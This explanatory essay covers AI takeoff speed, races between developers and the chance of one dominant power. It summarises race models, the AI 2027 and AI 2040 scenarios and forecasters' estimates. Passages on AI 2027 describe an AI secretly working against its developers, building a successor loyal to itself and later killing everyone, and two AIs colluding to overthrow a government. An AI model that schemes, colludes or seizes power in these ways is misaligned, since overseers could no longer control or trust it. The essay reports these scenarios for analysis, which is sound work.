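No state can make advanced chips alone, so several countries could make it hard for one state to keep the advantage to itself. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals, silicon wafers and machines that chipmakers need. These countries could refuse to supply the leader unless it shared its models.

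But they also depend on the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, and all four countries rely on American military support. A cutoff would also take effect slowly, since a leader that can't get new chips keeps the ones it has. If its stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, four months without deliveries would leave it with 26% less computing power than it would have had, and two years would leave it with 84% less. Suppliers could therefore do little to stop a software explosion that lasted a few months, unless they had cut off the leader long before it began.

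### The case for a joint project

MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, favour a project run by several democracies if the first AGI project might become a world government, but they don't claim that this is the best arrangement overall.

MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a private company's AI would answer to its chief executive, who might then become a dictator. The board might not prevent this, because the chief executive could outwit it, win it over or ignore it. If the board did keep control, power would lie with the company's largest shareholders. They also expect the government to step in anyway, so a private project would probably become a government project set up in a hurry and without allies.

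A single government in control of the project might become authoritarian, but if several governments shared control, the others could resist a member that did. A coalition would also have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain, so fewer countries could threaten the project. That would also make the coalition harder to stop if it behaved badly.

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democracies. They doubt the United States would give up enough power for a global project, and they fear such a project would be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of military government or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

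They also think a coalition of democracies would capture most of the benefit of including more people. Going from one ruler to 100 million citizens increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. But this comparison doesn't measure the range of views represented, and citizens of a few rich democracies may share assumptions that much of the world rejects.

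MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) proposes modelling the project on Intelsat, which several countries founded to own a global satellite communications system. Other writers had suggested the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, but MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat started under interim agreements in 1964 and adopted permanent ones that took effect in 1973. An AGI project could also start with temporary rules, and its members could later use AGI to help them design better ones.

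Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer fixed, weighted shares, though they accept that these could become very unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their independence, to give them less reason to steal its models or attack it.

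Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by MacAskill. But members would take time to agree, and giving more governments access would create more opportunities for theft. Voting rights would give members little power if one country had all the data centres and could seize them. The biggest obstacle may be that the United States has little reason to share control if it expects to win alone.

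The June ban gave allies a reason to want firm rights in such a project. The ban cut off foreign cyber defenders who worked with the United States, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described it as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. In October it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

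### How takeoff speed shifts the odds

A shorter takeoff gives governments less time to notice what a company is doing and step in. The executive order allowed officials 60 days just to design a testing framework, which would be a large part of a takeoff that lasted a few months.

Who gains the advantage depends on what drives the takeoff as well as how long it lasts. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. They expect power to be spread among many countries and industries if the explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology and expand the industries that make chips.

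A software explosion lasting a few months would give a company its best chance of holding the advantage, but when it ended the company would still have few factories and no army. Capturing or persuading its government would probably be more realistic than outgrowing the rest of the world. If the takeoff lasted a year or more, the government would have time to take control, and a single state would be the most likely holder. A coalition would have its best chance in a takeoff of several years, when the leader would need many new chips and its allies would have time to bargain for a share.

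Allies could also bargain before takeoff begins. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if countries work on them before the explosion. At that stage the leader still needs its allies' chips and can't be sure it will win.

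## Using a lead for safety or for dominance

A developer that gets ahead can slow down to make sure its AI is safe, or keep going and try to make its position permanent. Even a leader that wants to dominate has a reason to slow down, because an AI it can't control might take power itself. But slowing down gives rivals time to catch up, and they may be less careful.

### How much time a lead buys

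If a rival is four months behind in clock time, the leader can stop for at most four months before the rival catches up. If the rival doubles its pace, the leader has only two months. If the rival steals the leader's model three weeks into the stop, the lead could disappear almost at once.

The leader doesn't have to stop completely. If it keeps working, but more slowly than the rival, then

time until the rival draws level = lead in clock time/(1 - f)

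where f is the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's. At half the rival's speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months, and at 80% it lasts 20 months. In each case the leader gives up the same four months of progress, spread over a longer time.

A leader that would normally progress 25% faster than its rival can give up a fifth of its speed for safety and never lose its lead. A lasting advantage in computing power could therefore allow more safety work than a head start of a few months.

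In a faster takeoff, a four-month lead represents more progress, but a developer that uses the lead to pause still has only four months. AI systems might do years of safety research in that time, if the developer can trust their work. People would still need time to check the results, and governments would need time to act on them.

With the top American companies only weeks apart in late 2026, one that paused alone would soon fall behind another American company. If they all paused together, they might have several months before Chinese developers caught up.

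### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

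Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 - e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends directly on its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is Δ higher than the runner-up's. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety level to just below s - Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 - e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as s × e is no larger than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

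s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the hostility doubles the safety level to 0.4.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
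| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does teams knowing where they stand in the race. A leader will take risks to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind, and a team that knows it is weak will take risks to have any chance of winning.

There are exceptions. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger. This is because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When µ and e are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

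In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the no-knowledge case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test each other's products as soon as they are released, so they are probably closer to the riskier shared-knowledge case, although they can't see each other's unreleased models.

The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk than for estimating its size, because nobody knows the real value of µ. It doesn't include time, so a team can't pause, lose its lead or steal a rival's work. It also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other and know exactly how much risk each safety level brings. In reality, developers disagree about the danger, and the least worried may take the fewest precautions. The model leaves out safety research that one team can share with others. It also assumes that only the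 first AI matters, so it probably overstates the pressure to neglect safety if several developers would remain powerful.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a leader that has to make this choice. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

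In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The American lead grows to three months. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. The AI gradually gains the trust of the government and the army, and once it has enough robots it kills everyone. The longer lead didn't help the Americans because they didn't control the AI.

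In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The new model makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent catches up by December, so OpenBrain's two-month lead allowed about two months of slower development.

OpenBrain regains its lead by acquiring more computing power. The president forces the five next-largest American developers to sell it most of theirs, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's.

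A leader can use one lead for safety and the next for dominance. In the story, the president then uses the new lead to try to defeat China, and OpenBrain builds superintelligence in April. DeepCent's AI, which doesn't share its makers' goals, secretly makes a deal with the American one, and in 2030 the two AIs help overthrow the Chinese government. The world ends up with a government under American control. A small committee of executives and officials controls the AI, and the story leaves open whether the committee gives up that power.

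The slowdown works only because OpenBrain's researchers, with a lot of help from AI, learn to build trustworthy AI in about three months. The United States also has spare computing power at other companies. A leader without those advantages would have lost its lead for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point, but they don't recommend it.

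Real leaders may have even less time. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario so that two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to the situation in late 2026.

### What developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival was safe enough to deserve help, and the charter leaves the details to later agreements. It also gives little guidance if several companies get close at the same time.

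The companies' safety frameworks make slowing down depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic originally promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it revised its framework, dropping that promise and making a delay depend partly on whether it was leading the race. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company might not adopt them if others don't.

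These conditions make sense for a single company, since a careful developer that falls behind may leave the frontier to careless ones. But if every company waits for the others, none of them slows down. A promise that applies only to the leader is also weak when no company is clearly ahead.

### Winning first and pausing afterwards

Some people think the leader should secure its position first and then stop. Once nobody could challenge it, competition would no longer be a reason to hurry. It might also be able to win with AI much less capable than a superintelligence. Disarming rivals and keeping the peace are fairly narrow tasks, and many AI systems at the level of top human experts might be enough to do them. The winner could then take decades to work out how to build anything smarter.

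An AI able to disarm a nuclear power would already be very dangerous if its makers had misjudged its goals, and the leader would be most rushed just when it had to trust this AI. After the victory, the people in charge might not want to stop, because pressing on had brought them wealth and prestige, and they might also keep their power forever.

Rivals would have little reason to believe a promise to stop, because nobody could enforce it once the leader had won. A rival that feared domination would therefore still want to speed up its own work or sabotage the leader beforehand. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States leads a coalition and offers its members access to frontier AI. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its side of the bargain. They get no satisfying answer, because the United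 States won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.

The leader could make its promise more believable by letting rivals inspect its data centres before it won. But inspections would make it harder for the leader to win, since rivals could learn from what they saw and would know where to attack.

### AI 2040 and a verified slowdown

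*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, under which the United States would give up much of its lead in exchange for more time. In the scenario, which is not a forecast, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two countries don't have to trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. The countries would then set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were roughly as capable as top human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

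Research would be open too. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Hamamoto notes that with the methods public and progress limited, dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the frontier.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't make binding agreements, so they can only use the knowledge to compete. In Plan A, each side can use it to see whether the other is cheating. *Racing to the Precipice* also suggests that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

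The deal would also include a penalty for breaking it. China would build new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build some in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would risk losing the computing power it had placed near its rival.

Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared Plan A with other choices the United States could make in early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world.

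| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland has very little confidence in the exact figures, but they imply that using a lead for safety lengthens the takeoff by only about a month. Most of the estimated benefit over racing must therefore come from greater effort rather than extra time.

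China might accept an enforced tie because it is behind, so a tie would improve its position. It is harder to see why the United States would accept one. Alexander says the scenario simply assumes that America makes wise choices, while other countries act in their own interests. The common objections listed in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* include that America would never do it and that China would never do it. According to Hamamoto, five of Plan A's authors put the chance of it happening between 3% and 15%.

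A deal could also fail after both countries signed it. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine undermined it. Better chips and software would gradually make secret projects easier, and a country using its hidden chips might gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. One estimate in LessWrong's discussion of Plan A gives a secret project about a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing, and the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by then.

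## Estimates of the chance of one dominant power

Very few people have published a probability that one actor will end up dominant. Experts in large surveys usually estimate when AI will reach some milestone or how much it will speed up economic growth, and the best-known scenarios describe how one power might win but don't include a probability. The published figures come from individuals and small groups of forecasters. They vary widely, from 3% to 64%, mainly because they are answers to different questions.

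### The published numbers

Several figures come from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) uses Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making body at the top. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about futures in which AGI has not caused human extinction, including Metaculus' *will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). A Metaculus user, will_aldred, added *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

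*There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is a play-money betting market with only 18 traders. Its traders were discussing it when ChatGPT was less than 20 weeks old, so it dates from early 2023 or before. The other figures come from a forum essay and from Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about gradual takeoff.

| Source | What has to happen | Condition or time limit | Estimate |
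|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Transformative AI results in a singleton | By 2050 | 50%, later 33% |
| Metaculus | One AI company dominates the world economy | Five years after AGI, without extinction | 7%, later 3% |
| will_aldred | An AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI, without extinction | 6% |
| *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* | The first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists | None | 64% |
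| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future | None | 17% |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | No nation has such an advantage | Until at least 2100 | 25% |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | One project or AI is able to gain a decisive strategic advantage | Gradual takeoff | At least 30% |

Only Kokotajlo's estimate is conditional on takeoff speed, and he later withdrew one of the assumptions behind it. The table leaves out the shares from RAND's simulations because they are not probabilities. It also leaves out Hanson's estimate of much less than 1% because that is for a scenario in which the AI also turns against people.

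Forecasters disagreed widely on the singleton question, with Metaculus showing a range of 17% to 74% around the 50% estimate. By November 2025 the estimate had fallen to 33%, although the number of forecasters had grown only from 54 to 59. In a group that small, a few people changing their minds can change the estimate a lot.

The essay's percentages come from two pairs of guesses. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole dominance, and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, so the chance of both is one in six, or 17%. It gives a one-third chance that the project tries for a shared outcome instead, and a three-in-four chance that this attempt avoids catastrophe, so the chance of both is 25%. The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe.

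This calculation does not allow for rivals stopping a bid for dominance. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes such a case, in which rivals catch a secret project and force it to join a multinational one. If a quarter of the bids ended that way and another quarter still succeeded, the multipolar figure would rise from 25% to 42%.

### Judgments without numbers

The best-known writers on the subject have mostly described the chance in words rather than numbers. Bostrom thought a takeoff of weeks or less would almost certainly leave one dominant power. Christiano accepts that a major state might pull ahead, and Davidson thinks the leading country "likely could" outgrow the rest of the world if it stopped its technology from spreading.

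Turning these judgments into percentages would be a mistake. Davidson's judgment in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, for instance, is about what could happen if nobody attacked the leader, so the chance that it will happen must be lower.

Scott Alexander, who worked on "AI 2027", gives many probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* but none for a single dominant power. Alexander finds it hard to imagine a company's chief executive taking over, because the executive would need help from the staff who work on the AI's values and the security staff who should notice tampering. Alexander finds a takeover by people in government scarier, but thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent it. The closest number is a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential even if AI doesn't wipe it out. That figure covers abhorrent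 regimes, partly misaligned AI, engineered plagues and nuclear war.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Kokotajlo's 30% is for having the ability to take over, while the essay's 17% is for a nation using that ability. The betting market's condition is easier to meet than either of these. A superintelligence could be more powerful than any single government yet weaker than several acting together, which may partly explain why 64% is the highest figure.

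The figures also cover different actors. Metaculus forecasters gave a single company a 3% chance of dominating the economy, compared with 33% for a singleton of any kind. The two questions have different deadlines and may have attracted different people, but the gap suggests that forecasters who expect a singleton mostly think it would be a state, a coalition or an AI.

An estimate of the chance of one dominant power can depend more on how it treats rule by an AI than on anything else. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of one dominant nation at 17% and the chance of catastrophe at 58%. It counts any world in which AI has disempowered humanity as a catastrophe, even if a single AI is in charge. The same guesses give a 75% chance of one dominant actor if every catastrophe leaves one AI in charge, and a 40% chance of one dominant nation if we consider only futures in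 which humans keep control.

Shared control causes a similar problem. The essay classifies a joint superintelligence project run by all the nuclear powers as multipolar, but that project might be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows for a democratic world government.

The estimates also depend on their time limits, because power could be divided in 2035 and concentrated by 2060. In the essay, an outcome is multipolar only if it lasts until the end of the century. The betting market settles once a second superintelligence exists, even if one later defeats the other.

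### Building an estimate

One way to make a new estimate is to separate fast takeoffs from slow ones:

P(one dominant power) = P(fast) × P(one | fast) + P(slow) × P(one | slow)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(one | fast) is the chance of one dominant power if takeoff is fast. For this example, a fast takeoff lasts less than a year, and a dominant power is a company, state or coalition able to overpower everyone else. An AI that escapes human control doesn't count as one.

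There are a few published guesses about takeoff speed. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is based on a different definition, and Forethought instead estimates how much progress happens in a year.

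For one power to dominate after a fast takeoff, three things have to go its way:

- It is still ahead of its rivals' own research when its AI becomes strong enough to overpower them.
- Rivals don't close the gap by copying or stealing its work before then.
- Rivals don't stop it by sabotage, war or cutting off supplies.

All the inputs that follow are invented. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%. The leader's chance of staying ahead is 50%, the chance that copying then stays slow enough is 80%, and the chance that rivals then fail to intervene is 75%. Multiplying the last three gives 30% for P(one | fast). If P(one | slow) is 10%, then

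P(one dominant power) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 40% | 20% | 14% | 80% | 26% |
| Chance of one power if takeoff is fast | 30% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 34% |
| Chance of one power if takeoff is slow | 10% | 2% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

The chance of a fast takeoff is the most debated of the three inputs, but it affects the result least. Raising it by ten percentage points adds two points to the result, compared with four for P(one | fast) and six for P(one | slow). Speed matters only to the extent that a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one to leave a single winner. If Kokotajlo's 30% is right for a slow takeoff, P(one | fast) and P(one | slow) are equal in this example and speed makes no difference.

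Of the three conditions for a fast takeoff, the leader's ability to stay ahead affects the estimate most because it has the lowest starting probability. If it were certain, the estimated chance of one dominant power would rise from 18% to 30%. The estimate would rise only to 21% if copying were certain to stay slow, and only to 22% if rivals were certain not to intervene. Delaney's rough guesses about sabotage imply a 58% chance that China wouldn't delay American AI by six months or more. Using 58% instead of 75% for the chance that rivals wouldn't intervene lowers the estimate to about 15%.

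Each of the three chances has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. A project secretive enough to prevent copying may also escape its rivals' notice, which makes them less likely to intervene. Someone who estimated the conditions separately and multiplied them would get too low an answer. Long lists of conditions also tend to make estimates too low. Six conditions at 80% each leave only a 26% chance, and it's easy to forget routes to dominance that don't need all six.

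### A model in which takeoff speed cancels out

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid the split between fast and slow altogether. They imagine two power-seeking AIs, the second of which starts its takeoff some time after the first. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. One AI wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

In this model, both AIs need the same time for takeoff, so takeoff time cancels out. A faster takeoff would still matter if it changed one of the other three times, for instance by producing an AI that can prepare an attack sooner.

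In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, where the lag is probably months and attack and defence each take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and their model favours the attacker. They assume that an attack always succeeds against an AI that hasn't finished its defence, and that the two AIs can't make a deal. Applied to states, the model also leaves out existing defences, such as nuclear submarines.

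The chance of one winner depends heavily on the lag when attacks take a long time to prepare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack takes 12 months to prepare on average and a defence takes six, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three months. The chance of one winner is then 32% if the second AI is four months behind, but 10% if it is two weeks behind.

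### What the November 2026 forecasts change

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, less than a year will separate them, so these forecasts are a reason to raise the estimated chance of a fast takeoff. A simple model by Davidson, which they used as one of their methods, predicts superintelligence within about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. But most of the team's calculations are about when takeoff starts, and an early takeoff can still be slow.

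An early date also affects the other inputs, though not all in the same direction. China would have less time to replace American chips, so an American lead over China would be more likely to survive. An early date would do little to widen the gaps between the American companies, which are only weeks apart. Governments would have less time to notice the danger and intervene, but developers would also have less time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the model itself.

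Shorter timelines don't necessarily make a single winner more likely, because these effects can cancel out. In the invented example, doubling the chance of a fast takeoff to 80% raises the result from 18% to 26%. But if the chance that copying stays slow also falls from 80% to 40%, the result is 14%, lower than the original 18%.

The new forecasts contain no evidence about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, how quickly a leader could turn software into weapons and factories, or whether that leader would use an advantage. The Metaculus figures in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so they don't reflect the new timelines.
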